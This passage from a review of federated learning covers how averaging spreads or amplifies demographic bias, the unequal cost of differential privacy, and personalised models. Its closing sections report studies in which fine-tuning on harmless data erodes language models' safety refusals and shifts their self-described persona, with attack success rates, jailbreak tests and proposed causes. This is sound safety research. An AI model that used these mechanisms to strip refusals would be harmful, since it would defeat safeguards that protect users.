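Their influence measure is better evidence. In each round $t$, they recompute the average without party $i$'s update and check how the gap on party $j$'s data changes. Then they sum over all $T$ rounds:

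$$I_{i,j} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\Delta(\theta_{t,-i}, D_j) - \Delta(\theta_t, D_j)\right]$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the averaged model, $\theta_{t,-i}$ is the same average without party $i$, and $\Delta$ is the fairness gap on party $j$'s data $D_j$. If leaving out party $i$ widens the gap, the party was helping and its influence is positive. Parties with large standalone gaps tended to have a negative influence on the others, and for the five most biased parties the harm accumulated throughout training.

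This is close to a causal test, but it only covers one round at a time. After each comparison, training continues from the average that includes party $i$. The sum therefore doesn't show what would have happened if that party had never joined, since the other parties' later updates would also have been different. Measuring that would have required retraining the federation 51 times, leaving out a different party each time.

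Chang and Shokri traced how the bias spreads by examining the network's first layer. Each input has its own weights there, so they could identify the 104 weights, out of 1,792, that apply to a person's sex. When a biased party trained the shared model on its own data, those weights grew relative to the rest of the layer, and the model's predictions came to depend more on sex. The weights shrank when the least biased party trained the model. The server then averaged the parties' results, so each party began the next round with sex-related weights that partly reflected the most biased parties' training.

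They checked the role of these weights by rescaling them in the finished model and leaving everything else alone.

| Sex-reading weights multiplied by | Equalised odds gap | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.779 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.198 | 0.217 | 0.785 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Rescaling the other weights in the first layer barely changed the gap, so the 104 weights control it. Shrinking them removes three quarters of the bias and lowers accuracy by 0.006.

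That result is less surprising given that the network received each person's sex as an input, so any direct discrimination has to act through the weights on that input. Many real systems leave out sex and race. A model can then infer them from other inputs, such as a postcode that predicts race, and there is no separate block of weights to inspect or shrink. Chang and Shokri leave that case to future work. The problem is harder still with a language model, which can infer a person's sex from a name, a pronoun or the topic of a conversation.

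A remedy they tested supports their account that the bias enters during local training. Each party weighted its training examples by sex and income label to counter the imbalance in its own data, and the federation then trained as usual. The gap between the sexes fell from 0.198 to 0.045, while accuracy dropped slightly, from 0.785 to 0.781. But the gap between racial groups rose slightly, from 0.514 to 0.521, and women's results improved partly by making men's worse. The remedy also requires the parties to agree on which attribute to correct, and many of them had a small gap on one attribute and a large gap on the other.

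### Can the average be more biased than every client?

Oh and Bui argue that federated averaging can create a larger bias as well as spread an existing one. In their account, when clients are biased in different directions, their updates can interfere and give the shared model a bias "beyond any individual client's". They offer no experiment, and one of the two works they cite for this claim is the original paper on federated averaging, which did not measure demographic bias.

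In the simplest case the claim is false. Let $g(w)$ be the signed gap of a model with weights $w$, meaning group A's result minus group B's on some fixed set of people. Suppose $g$ is linear in the weights. If the server gives client $k$ the share $p_k$, and the shares add up to 1, then

$$g\left(\sum_k p_k w_k\right) = \sum_k p_k\, g(w_k)$$

The averaged model's gap is then the average of the clients' gaps, so biases in opposite directions partly cancel. The averaged model is at most as biased as the most biased client, because an average can't lie outside the range of its inputs.

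The condition holds for the difference in average score between two groups when a linear model computes the scores. It stops holding once the lender turns scores into decisions. For example, two banks might score applicants on whether they have a steady job and whether they own a home, and approve anyone who scores at least 0.4. Bank 1's model gives one point for a job and nothing for a home, and Bank 2's does the reverse. The averaged model gives half a point for each, so it approves anyone with either a job or a home.

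In group A, 50% of people have only a job, 40% have only a home and 10% have neither. In group B, 45% have both and 55% have neither.

| Model | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 50% | 45% | +5 points |
| Bank 2 | 40% | 45% | −5 points |
| Averaged | 90% | 45% | +45 points |

Averaging has turned two small biases in opposite directions into a very large one. So Oh and Bui are right that this can happen, and it does not require a neural network. The example is contrived, though, and the result depends on the cut-off. If the banks approved only scores of 0.6 or more, the averaged model would accept only people with both a job and a home, and the gap would be 45 points in favour of group B.

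Federated averaging can also amplify bias in adapters, because averaging the factors $B$ and $A$ separately introduces an error. If each factor is again a single number, client 1 might have $B = 3$ and $A = 1$, while client 2 has $B = 1$ and $A = 3$. Each client's product is 3, but the averaged factors are both 2, so their product is 4. If the fairness gap is proportional to the product, the merged adapter's fairness gap is a third larger than either client's.

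For two clients with equal weight, the error is

$$\bar{B}\bar{A} - \frac{B_1A_1 + B_2A_2}{2} = -\frac{(B_1 - B_2)(A_1 - A_2)}{4}$$

where $\bar{B}$ and $\bar{A}$ are the averaged factors. In the example this is −(2)(−2)/4 = 1. The error can also make the merged change too small, as it does when one client has larger values for both factors. It shrinks quickly as the clients become more alike, because it is the product of two differences. All clients start each round from the same factors, so after a short spell of local training the differences should be small. Long local training on very different data carries more risk.

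Both examples show that an average can be worse than every client, but not how often this happens. In the limited evidence from Chang and Shokri, the average was not worse than every client. They measured the demographic parity gap on the income task before and after averaging, for the most biased and the least biased party. Averaging lowered the gap for the most biased party's newly trained model and raised it for the least biased party's, so the shared model fell between the two, as it would if the gap were linear.

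### Language and vision-language models

A network with 1,792 weights in its first layer is far smaller than a foundation model, and there is little evidence on large models. In the most informative test, which concerns languages, Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026), in *Optimizing Multilingual LLMs via Federated Learning*, trained LoRA adapters for a language model with 2 billion parameters. Each of eight clients held about 49,000 instructions and answers in one language, from English to Basque. The server averaged each adapter's two factors separately.

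Sant and colleagues scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording a model reproduces in the same order. They conclude that federated training made the model fairer, because scores varied less between languages than in the starting model. They also publish results for standalone and pooled training. The next table averages their scores over three languages that were plentiful in the model's original training data (English, Spanish and German) and three that were scarce (Serbian, Croatian and Basque). The standalone averages use each model's score on its own language only.

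| Model | Plentiful languages | Scarce languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.231 | 0.093 | 0.14 |
| Standalone models | 0.270 | 0.187 | 0.08 |
| Pooled-data model | 0.278 | 0.189 | 0.09 |
| Federated model | 0.251 | 0.149 | 0.10 |

The federated model is fairer than the starting model, but less fair than the models the clients could have trained alone. All eight clients got worse results in their own language from the federated model than from their standalone model, and the scarce languages lost most. The English score fell by 6%, from 0.351 to 0.330, and the Basque score by 23%, from 0.143 to 0.110. A comparison with the starting model does not show this loss, which would matter to a Basque organisation deciding whether to join.

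Some of the loss may come from shorter training. Sant and colleagues used different stopping rules, and the standalone Basque model trained for about 70,000 steps, compared with 11,200 for the whole federation. ROUGE-L is also a crude way to compare languages, since a language with many word endings tends to have fewer exact matches. This affects the differences between languages in the table more than the changes within one language.

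They then mixed the clients' data so that 15% of each client's data was in a single language and the rest was multilingual, keeping the total amount the same. The score for the scarce languages rose from 0.149 to 0.173, and the gap between them and the plentiful languages shrank to 0.09, the same as with pooling. Heterogeneous data therefore seem to be at least part of the problem, although the mixed federation also trained for nearly seven times as many steps. In practice, an operator can't reshuffle its clients' private data this way.

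In *Mitigating Group-Level Fairness Disparities in Federated Visual Language Models*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP, a model that matches images with text, across five clients with differing collections of faces. In smile detection, federated averaging raised accuracy from CLIP's original 0.848 to 0.903 and cut the equalised odds gap between men and women from 0.211 to 0.037.

The result for guessing whether a person is young or old is less convincing. The equalised odds gap fell from 0.562 to 0.085, but accuracy also fell, from 0.601 to 0.534, where random guessing would get 0.5. A model that puts nearly everyone in the same age group has a small gap because it hardly distinguishes between people. The smile accuracy is also hard to reconcile with another of their tables, which varies how much the clients' data differ. In that table, federated averaging reaches an accuracy of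 at most 0.605 on the same task. They give no standalone or pooled results for ordinary averaging, so even a reliable improvement could have come from training on faces in general rather than from federation.

*FairFedMed* (2025) is closer to a real use. It trains on eye scans, starts from CLIP, and uses federated averaging as a baseline for a method that adapts to each racial group. Such data are still rare in this research. The review *Fairness in Federated Learning*, which covers papers up to the end of 2024, found only one on fairness between demographic groups that was motivated by real federated data and also tested its method on them.

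None of these results shows whether federated training makes a language model's writing more prejudiced. Sant and colleagues measured the quality of answers in different languages, but a model can answer equally well in Basque and English and still produce the same stereotypes in both. A direct test would compare stereotyped outputs from the starting, standalone, pooled and federated models after equal amounts of training.

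### The unequal cost of differential privacy

Operators of federated systems often add differential privacy, which can hurt small groups even when averaging does not. It caps each client's update and adds noise to the total, and both steps tend to hurt small groups more than large ones.

Suppose a federation has 90 clients from a majority group and 10 from a minority. The shared model already fits the majority well, so each majority client sends an update of only 0.5 to a weight that matters to its group. It fits the minority badly, so each minority client sends an update of 4 to a different weight. Without any protection, the updates total 45 for the majority's weight and 40 for the minority's.

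Now the server caps every update at 1. The majority's total is still 45, but the minority's falls to 10. The server then adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each total, which is 11% of the majority's total and 50% of the minority's. The noise partly averages out over many rounds, though each extra round uses more of the privacy budget. The loss from the cap does not average out, because the cap only ever shrinks updates.

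In experiments, disadvantaged groups often lose more accuracy than others when developers add privacy protection. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), reports this pattern and attributes it to these groups' smaller amounts of data. It adds that a model required to perform equally well for a small group may memorise that group's few examples, which puts its members' privacy at greater risk. So an operator can't always fix the unequal loss by pushing harder for equal accuracy.

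Accuracy and stereotyping do not always change together. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, tested VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from the start with differential privacy at ε = 2. They compared it with two ordinary models, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. One type of test pairs a stereotyped sentence with an alternative and measures the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the stereotyped one as more likely, so a neutral model would score 50.

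| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns that depend on beliefs about occupations | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| Pronouns that grammar alone can settle | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Sentence pairs on nine kinds of bias | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |

VaultGemma was less stereotyped on the first and third tests and about the same on the second. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that the privacy method weakens learned associations between groups and stereotypes. But the improvement did not carry over reliably to text the models wrote. On one set of prompts, VaultGemma's gap in how favourably it wrote about men and women was 0.75 percentage points, compared with 5.36 for Gemma 3. On another set, the gap was 2.35 points for VaultGemma and 0.90 for Gemma 3. VaultGemma did no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, so its neutral score there is little evidence that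 it is unbiased.

The comparison also lacks a non-private model that otherwise matches VaultGemma. Gemma 3 is the same size but has a different design, while Gemma 2 has a related design but is twice the size. In a separate test, VaultGemma was slightly worse than both at telling a sensible follow-up sentence from an irrelevant one, and the models that did better were also more stereotyped. VaultGemma may simply have learned less about language, including stereotypes.

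Tenorio and colleagues also cite Srivastava and colleagues (2024), who found that differential privacy during fine-tuning made stereotyped outputs more common, apparently because it reduced the influence of examples that contradicted the stereotype. The two findings are compatible, since privacy noise during pretraining may prevent a model from learning some stereotypes, while noise during fine-tuning may prevent a model that already has them from unlearning them. The fine-tuning result is more relevant to federated personalisation, which usually starts from a pretrained model. VaultGemma's guarantee also covers single training examples, whereas a federated system that protects whole clients limits the combined influence of everything a client learns in a round.

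## Does a separate model for each client make results fairer?

Giving each client a separate model sometimes makes results fairer. In experiments on census and hospital records, personalised federated models were usually fairer than models that clients trained alone, but not reliably fairer than one shared model.

The argument for personalisation is that a shared model mostly fits the majority, so it fits clients with unusual data poorly. Personalisation might also limit the spread of bias from one client to another, which Chang and Shokri observed. *Mitigating Health Disparities with Fairness-Aware Personalization in Federated Learning* (Wang, Guo and Choo, 2024) makes this argument for a design in which clients share most of a model but each keeps its own final part.

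A separate model for each client may not make results fairer, because it learns prejudice in the client's data as readily as any other pattern. If a lender's past decisions were unfair to women, a model trained on those decisions will repeat the unfairness and still score well on the lender's own records. A separate model also can't learn much about a minority from a client with only 20 records from that group, whereas fifty such clients together have 1,000.

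Many methods therefore compromise between the two. One of them, Ditto, trains a shared model $w$ by federated averaging and gives client $k$ a personal model $\theta_k$ that minimises

$$L_k(\theta_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta_k - w\rVert^2$$

Here $L_k$ is the error on the client's own data. If $\lambda$ is 0, the client ignores the shared model, and as $\lambda$ grows, the personal model approaches the shared one. In the first example of federated averaging, client B's best weight was −1, but the shared weight was 0.8. With $\lambda = 2$, B's personal weight is −0.1 and its error falls from 3.24 to 0.81. A's error also falls, from 0.04 to 0.01.

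### Clustering and local tuning on census records

Clustered federated learning trains one model for each set of similar clients. In one such method, IFCA, the server keeps several models. Each client tests all of them on its own data, picks the one with the lowest error and trains it further. The server then averages the results for each model separately. In local tuning, each client trains its own copy of one shared model a little further on its own data.

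In *Friends in Unexpected Places*, Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024) compared federated averaging with three clustering methods and one form of local tuning. Like Chang and Shokri, they used 51 census clients and small networks. They measured the demographic parity gap on each client's own data and averaged it over the clients.

| Task and groups | Federated methods compared with standalone models | Clustering compared with federated averaging | Local tuning compared with federated averaging |
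|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, race | Fairer | Slightly less fair | Fairer |
| Employment, sex | Fairer | Fairer | Fairer |
| Income, sex | Less fair | Slightly fairer | Slightly fairer |

The result in the first row probably arises because clustering splits up scarce data. In most states, employed White people made up about 35% of the records and employed people of other races about 10%. Clustering leaves each model with fewer examples of the smaller group, while local tuning starts from a model trained on everyone's data. In another test, with five simulated clients, IFCA put the clients with more White people's records in one cluster and those with more records of other races in another, although it assigns clients only by model error. Clustering was again less fair than federated averaging.

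Some of the differences between the methods may come from their training settings. Federated averaging and local tuning took ten passes over the data per round with a small step size, while clustering took one pass with a step size fifty times as large. Another weakness of the comparison is that Yang and colleagues show the results in plots but not in tables.

Their mathematical analysis shows that a better average can hide losses. It uses the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference between groups in the acceptance rate of qualified people. In one of their simulations, a model accepts everyone whose score exceeds a cut-off. In cluster 1, qualified applicants score 7 on average in group A and 6 in group B, while unqualified applicants score 4 and 3. In cluster 2, every average is 3 points higher. All scores have a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate cut-off is 5 for cluster 1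 and 8 for cluster 2. If the clusters are equally large, the most accurate shared cut-off is 6.5.

| Cluster and cut-off | Qualified accepted, group A | Qualified accepted, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1, own (5) | 98% | 84% | 14 points |
| Cluster 1, shared (6.5) | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| Cluster 2, own (8) | 98% | 84% | 14 points |
| Cluster 2, shared (6.5) | 100% | 99% | 1 point |

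Separate cut-offs reduce the average gap from about 19 points to 14, but by this measure they make cluster 2 less fair. Equalised odds also compares acceptance rates for unqualified applicants, which in cluster 2 are 69% for group A and 31% for group B under the shared cut-off. By that measure, separate cut-offs make both clusters fairer.

Yang and colleagues also change IFCA so that a client considers fairness when it chooses a cluster. Client $i$ picks the model $\Theta_k$ that minimises

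$$\gamma F_i(\Theta_k) + (1-\gamma)\Psi_i(\Theta_k)$$

where $F_i$ is the error and $\Psi_i$ the fairness gap on the client's data. The setting $\gamma$ runs from 0, which considers only fairness, to 1, which gives ordinary IFCA. On the census records the effect was small. The demographic parity gap between the sexes on the income task fell from 0.0836 to 0.0823, and accuracy fell from 0.7481 to 0.7469. The largest improvement was in the equal opportunity gap by race on the employment task, from 0.0732 to 0.0653.

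### When each client belongs to one group

*Advancing Personalized Federated Learning* (Galli, Jung and colleagues, 2023) reports much clearer gains, but in conditions that strongly favour separate models. Galli and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, 800 in a majority group and 200 in a minority, with ten data points each. Each user picked the better of two models, trained it and added noise before sending it to the server. The server then clustered the noisy models and averaged each cluster. The two-model system was fairer than a single shared model on demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds at every noise level they tried. More noise made the results less fair, and Galli and colleagues suggest this was because it weakened the minority's influence.

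The two groups had opposite labelling rules. A high value meant "loan approved" for the majority and "loan denied" for the minority, so a model fitted to the majority would be wrong about almost everyone in the minority. A repeat of the test used images of handwritten characters, with the minority's images rotated. The rules were again opposite, with even numbers counting as positive for one group and odd numbers for the other. Gains in such tests are weak evidence of gains for groups whose data differ only moderately.

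Each simulated user also belonged to a single group, and there were as many models as groups, so clustering could give each group its own model. A client such as a hospital or bank serves several groups, and Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, warn against assuming that each client represents only one.

The privacy protection in the image test was also weak. Galli and colleagues used a variant of differential privacy that makes clients with similar models hard to tell apart. Its privacy parameter grows with the number of model weights, and the image network had 206,590. At the strongest noise level in the fairness test, the parameter is about 52,000, too high for a meaningful guarantee. Galli and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that moderate noise stopped one known attack from reconstructing the images.

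### Hospital records

*Analyzing the Impact of Personalization on Fairness in Federated Learning for Healthcare* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 42 US hospitals, the most realistic clients in this research. The models predicted whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital, using data up to 24 or 48 hours into the stay. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on records from a single medical centre, divided among 20 artificial clients. The table gives the average equalised odds gap between racial groups, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets.

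| Clients and prediction time | Standalone | Federated averaging | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 hospitals, 24 hours | 0.694 (0.100) | 0.262 (0.041) | 0.274 (0.035) |
| 42 hospitals, 48 hours | 0.501 (0.057) | 0.124 (0.015) | 0.169 (0.046) |
| 20 artificial clients, 24 hours | 0.547 (0.019) | 0.420 (0.056) | 0.478 (0.042) |
| 20 artificial clients, 48 hours | 0.545 (0.016) | 0.442 (0.035) | 0.525 (0.029) |

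Ditto was fairer than standalone training in all four rows but less fair than federated averaging. Wang and colleagues also measured gaps by sex and age, and Ditto's gap was larger than that of federated averaging in ten of the twelve comparisons. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and none was statistically significant on the 24-hour task. The comparisons aren't independent, because the gaps for race, sex and age come from the same models. They provide no evidence that personalisation is fairer than federated averaging, and weak evidence that it is slightly less fair. Wang and colleagues suggest that a personal model inherits some of the standalone model's bias because it lies between that model and the shared one.

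Chance probably accounts for a good part of the measured gaps, because some hospitals had few deaths in their test data. Wang and colleagues included only hospitals with more than 100 deaths and kept 15% of each hospital's data for testing, so the smallest had only about 15 deaths in its test data, spread over several racial groups. If a group has two deaths, the model's detection rate for it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

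Wang and colleagues also report that personalisation made results fairer at hospitals with large standalone gaps and could make them less fair at hospitals with small ones. This matches Chang and Shokri's finding for ordinary federated averaging and calls for the same caution, especially because the standalone gaps are so noisy.

Much research on fairness in federated healthcare is about whether every hospital gets an equally good model, rather than whether a model works equally well for different groups of patients. Half of the 38 studies in the review *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* tackled fairness between hospitals. For example, Zhou combined clustering with personalisation on the same intensive-care database that supplied the 42 hospitals. This nearly removed the link between a hospital's size and its model's performance, but the overall score fell from about 0.933 to 0.903.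 The result is useful for small hospitals, but equally accurate models could still all serve the same minority badly. Salazar and colleagues found 231 federated-learning works with fairness, bias or a related word in the title, of which only 48 specifically addressed fairness between demographic groups.

### Fair in every client, unfair overall

Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *pFedFair*, give a theoretical reason for separate models. They consider clients that share the same true relation between features and labels, and that each want demographic parity among their own applicants. One model would be best for all these clients without the fairness requirement, but the requirement may make different models necessary for clients whose majority groups differ.

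Suppose a company has two branches with 100 applicants each. Branch 1 has 80 men and 20 women, and branch 2 has 20 men and 80 women. In both, 60% of the men and 40% of the women are qualified, and a model can tell perfectly who is qualified. Demographic parity requires each branch to accept men and women at the same rate. Branch 1 makes the fewest mistakes by accepting 60% of each sex, which means accepting four unqualified women. Branch 2 makes the fewest by accepting 40%, which means rejecting four qualified men. A single model would have to use the same rate in both branches, and any rate from 40% to 60% leads to 20 mistakes in total, compared with eight for separate models.

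| Policy | Mistakes among 200 applicants | Gap within each branch | Gap across the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept exactly the qualified | 0 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Accept 50% of each sex in both branches | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate rates of 60% and 40% | 8 | 0 | 12 points |

Separate models make fewer mistakes than a single fair model, and each branch is fair when measured on its own. But the company as a whole accepts 56 of 100 men and 44 of 100 women, because most women applied to the stricter branch. Unrelated employers might reasonably check only their own applicants, but a company that runs both branches needs to check the total as well.

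The argument also depends on the choice of demographic parity. Under equalised odds, both branches could share the model that accepts everyone who is qualified and no one else. Lei and colleagues give a formula for the minimum disadvantage of sharing a model, which the example does not need. As printed, the formula can never exceed zero, so it does not guarantee any disadvantage.

Lei and colleagues' method, pFedFair, trains the shared model for accuracy. Each client keeps a personal model close to the shared one, with a penalty for unfairness on the client's own data. They tested it on census income data divided among five simulated clients. The majority sex at client 1 was in the minority overall. The gaps below are twice the usual demographic parity gap, because they add the gap in negative decisions to the gap in positive ones. The pFedMe method personalises models much as Ditto does.

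| Method | Fairness penalty | Accuracy, client 1 | Gap, client 1 | Average gap, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | No | 85.1% | 0.188 | 0.266 |
| pFedMe | No | 85.5% | 0.231 | 0.282 |
| Standalone | Yes | 81.9% | 0.037 | 0.030 |
| Federated averaging | Yes | 81.9% | 0.104 | 0.064 |
| pFedMe | Yes | 81.4% | 0.070 | 0.034 |
| pFedFair | Yes | 84.7% | 0.031 | 0.023 |

Personalisation without a penalty did not make the results fairer. Client 1's gap rose from 0.188 to 0.231, although this could be chance, since the five clients had only about 3,000 test records between them. The penalty made a far larger difference. When Lei and colleagues applied it to a single shared model, client 1 had a larger gap than the others and lost 3.2 points of accuracy, as their argument implies. With pFedFair, client 1 lost only 0.4 points. But these gaps are all local, so there could still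 be a gap across the whole population, as with the two branches.

### Do these results apply to language models?

All of these experiments used classifiers, and none tested a model that writes text. Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used tables and medical records, Galli and colleagues used synthetic points and handwritten characters, and Lei and colleagues used tables and photographs of faces.

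In Sant and colleagues' multilingual experiment, the standalone adapters beat the federated one, which gives local models some support, but the experiment did not measure prejudice. The standalone adapters started from a pretrained language model, so a client with little data could draw on what the model had already learned. The small classifiers in the census experiments were not pretrained, so the shortage of minority examples may matter less for language models. However, a pretrained model may also introduce stereotypes absent from the client's own data.

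Local fairness may not be measurable for a personal assistant. A hospital can compare its model's errors across its patients, but when an assistant has only one user, there is nobody to compare that user with. Detecting a gap in how well assistants serve different groups requires comparing many users and knowing which group each one belongs to.

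## Does ordinary fine-tuning on clients' data wear down safety behaviour?

Harmless training data can wear down a model's safety behaviour, but the measured losses range from almost nothing to most of its refusals. The best measurements come from single models trained in one place, so they apply more directly to a client that fine-tunes its own copy than to a model that many clients train together.

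Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can compromise a model's safety, and that ordinary instruction data could also weaken the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Das, Borah and colleagues summarise the effect of harmless data as a drop of up to 30% in correct refusals after a few thousand examples (*Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, 2025).

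### Tests on mathematics, sentiment and code

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, report some of the largest losses of safety behaviour. They first trained the base version of Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests, using 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that look harmful. They then trained a LoRA adapter on one of three harmless tasks and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers in a harmful way. Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to flag unsafe text, classified the answers.

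The attack success rate was 66.0% after training on school mathematics problems, 46.4% after training on Python code, and 6.2% after training on film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The rate before this training was presumably close to zero, since the best remedies tested kept it below 1%.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, used the same mathematics problems and the same judge but got a very different result. They started from models that Meta and Alibaba had already aligned, and gave each one 1,840 harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before fine-tuning and in the version that did best on the new task.

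| Training task | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| True-or-false reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Of the 16 trained models, five became safer and eight became less safe by under 3 points. Training Llama 8B on mathematics raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 46% to 68%, while its rate of harmful answers rose by only 1.8 points.

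The difference from the 66.0% may come from the safety training. A model trained to refuse on 10,000 examples probably loses that behaviour more easily than one that a company has aligned extensively. The two teams also used different harmful prompts.

But a model aligned by a company can still lose much of its safety behaviour. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned the same Llama 8B model on four harmless tasks, one after another: general instructions, school mathematics, medical multiple-choice questions and reading comprehension. The attack success rate was 3.2% before this fine-tuning and averaged 44.2% over the four stages. For Qwen2.5 7B, the corresponding figures were 2.1% and 36.7%.

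Bach and colleagues' settings may explain some of this. They made one pass over each dataset, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful answers usually became more common in the first two passes and rarer again by the fifth. Bach and colleagues also put the general instructions first to reduce excessive refusals, so part of the change was deliberate.

These models all have between 1 and 8 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards but about the size a client could adapt on its own hardware.

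### When a changed format looks like lost safety

The two largest rises in the table are probably measurement errors. The multiple-choice data trained the models to reply with a single letter, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the Qwen models then answered harmful requests in much the same way. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a reply of "C" doesn't help anyone do harm. The models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, and this was wrongly counted as a loss of safety.

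Even when a model's answers make sense, the measured effect of fine-tuning on safety depends on the test. After mathematics training, Llama 8B gave fewer harmful answers on one set of prompts and more on another. Counting refusals gives different results from counting harmful answers, because a model can respond to a harmful request without refusing, by giving a warning or harmless general information. During training on general instructions, the 1-billion-weight Llama complied with harmful requests more often but gave fewer harmful answers.

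This objection does not explain the largest losses that Alssum and colleagues found, which came from mathematics and code, because both tasks call for full written answers. The smallest loss came from sentiment labelling, which calls for one-word answers, and it may be misleading. A model that replies "negative" to a request for a bomb recipe is harmless, but its reply doesn't show whether it would still refuse if it went back to writing sentences.

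The objection applies more strongly to the four-task sequence because it included multiple-choice questions. Bach and colleagues trace most of the damage to short-answer examples, which call for much terser replies than the model usually gives. Such examples might weaken refusals, or they might produce terse replies that a judge misreads. Another of their tests used only general instructions, so this doubt applies less to it. In that test, training on 3,000 random examples raised the attack success rate from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama 8B and from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen2.5 7B. A real loss of several points therefore seems likely in some well-aligned small models, but a loss of 40 points or more needs better evidence.

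### Persona drift and the training objective

Fine-tuning can also change how a model describes its own character. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, studied how this depends on the training objective, the quantity that training minimises. They kept the data, the adapters and the model (mostly Llama 3.1 8B) the same and compared six objectives:

- Plain supervised fine-tuning makes the reference answers more likely.
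- DPO makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one.
- ORPO combines the two.
- KL regularisation adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities move away from the original model's.
- Conditional fine-tuning puts a label such as "safe" before each input.
- Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model learns to link such behaviour to being asked for it.

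The researchers measured persona drift by asking the model questions that test for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and recording how likely it was to give the answer that fits the trait. They also tried five standard methods of getting round refusals. The table shows the results of training on school mathematics. The attack success rates are averages over all amounts of training, with 95% margins of 1.0 to 1.6 points.

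| Objective | Persona drift after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Largest | 8.5% |
| DPO | Clear | 9.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | Close to plain fine-tuning | 10.1% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Some | 9.5% |
| ORPO | Almost none | 6.8% |
| KL regularisation | Almost none | 11.5% |

With less training, most of the drift was too small to distinguish from chance. Scores for toxicity, gender bias and truthfulness stayed fairly level throughout, so an operator tracking only those scores would have missed the change.

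ORPO's advantage may not come from the objective alone, because its training pairs included unsafe answers as the ones to reject. DPO also had such pairs and still drifted, so the extra data can't be the whole explanation. KL regularisation kept the persona stable without such pairs, which makes its result more informative. But it also had the highest average attack success rate, so a stable persona evidently doesn't guarantee robust refusals, although Vennemeyer and colleagues write that KL regularisation slowed the rise at larger budgets. The persona test is also a questionnaire, and a model that agrees with a narcissistic statement may still treat its users well.

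The largest budget, 800,000 tokens (word fragments), is still not much data. It corresponds to roughly 1,500 mathematics examples, which average about 525 tokens each by Vishnubhotla and colleagues' count. A federation of 100 clients with 8,000 tokens each would use that much in one round. But each copy of the model would train on only 8,000 tokens before the server averaged the copies, and the experiment does not show whether the total or the amount per copy matters.

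### Why would harmless data weaken refusals?

One explanation is that safety training is shallow, mainly changing how an answer begins. If the first words are "I can't help with that", the rest of the refusal follows. Answers to mathematics problems never begin that way, so training on them makes a helpful opening more likely, perhaps for harmful requests too. Safety training may also be shallow in the model's weights. Das and colleagues cite research showing that it changes the weights only slightly, and a slight change should be easier to undo.

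Alssum and colleagues attribute the loss of safety behaviour during fine-tuning to forgetting. A neural network uses many of the same weights for different skills, so training on a new task can overwrite an old skill unless something in the data preserves it. Their strongest evidence is that adding a few hundred safety examples to the new training data nearly eliminates the decline in safety.

Bach and colleagues propose that the model also drifts back towards its state before safety training. They ranked the general-instruction examples by gradient norm, which measures how strongly each one pulls on the model's weights. When they trained Qwen2.5 7B on the 20% of examples with the highest norms, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4%. When they used the 20% closest to the median, it rose to only 5.8%. The high-norm examples also left the model's outputs closer to those of the version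 without safety training.

Capping the size of each example's push on the weights helped little, so size isn't the only factor. The evidence on direction is weaker. Stronger examples pushed more towards the old weights, but only in the last layer, and the correlations were between 0.18 and 0.41.

A further proposed cause is overlap between the task data and the safety data. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse training that mixes the two, with a weight $\lambda$ on the safety data. They prove an upper limit on how much task performance the mixing can cost:

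$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x \in \text{both}} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{KL}\left(\hat{\mu}(x) \,|\, \mu_f(x)\right)$$

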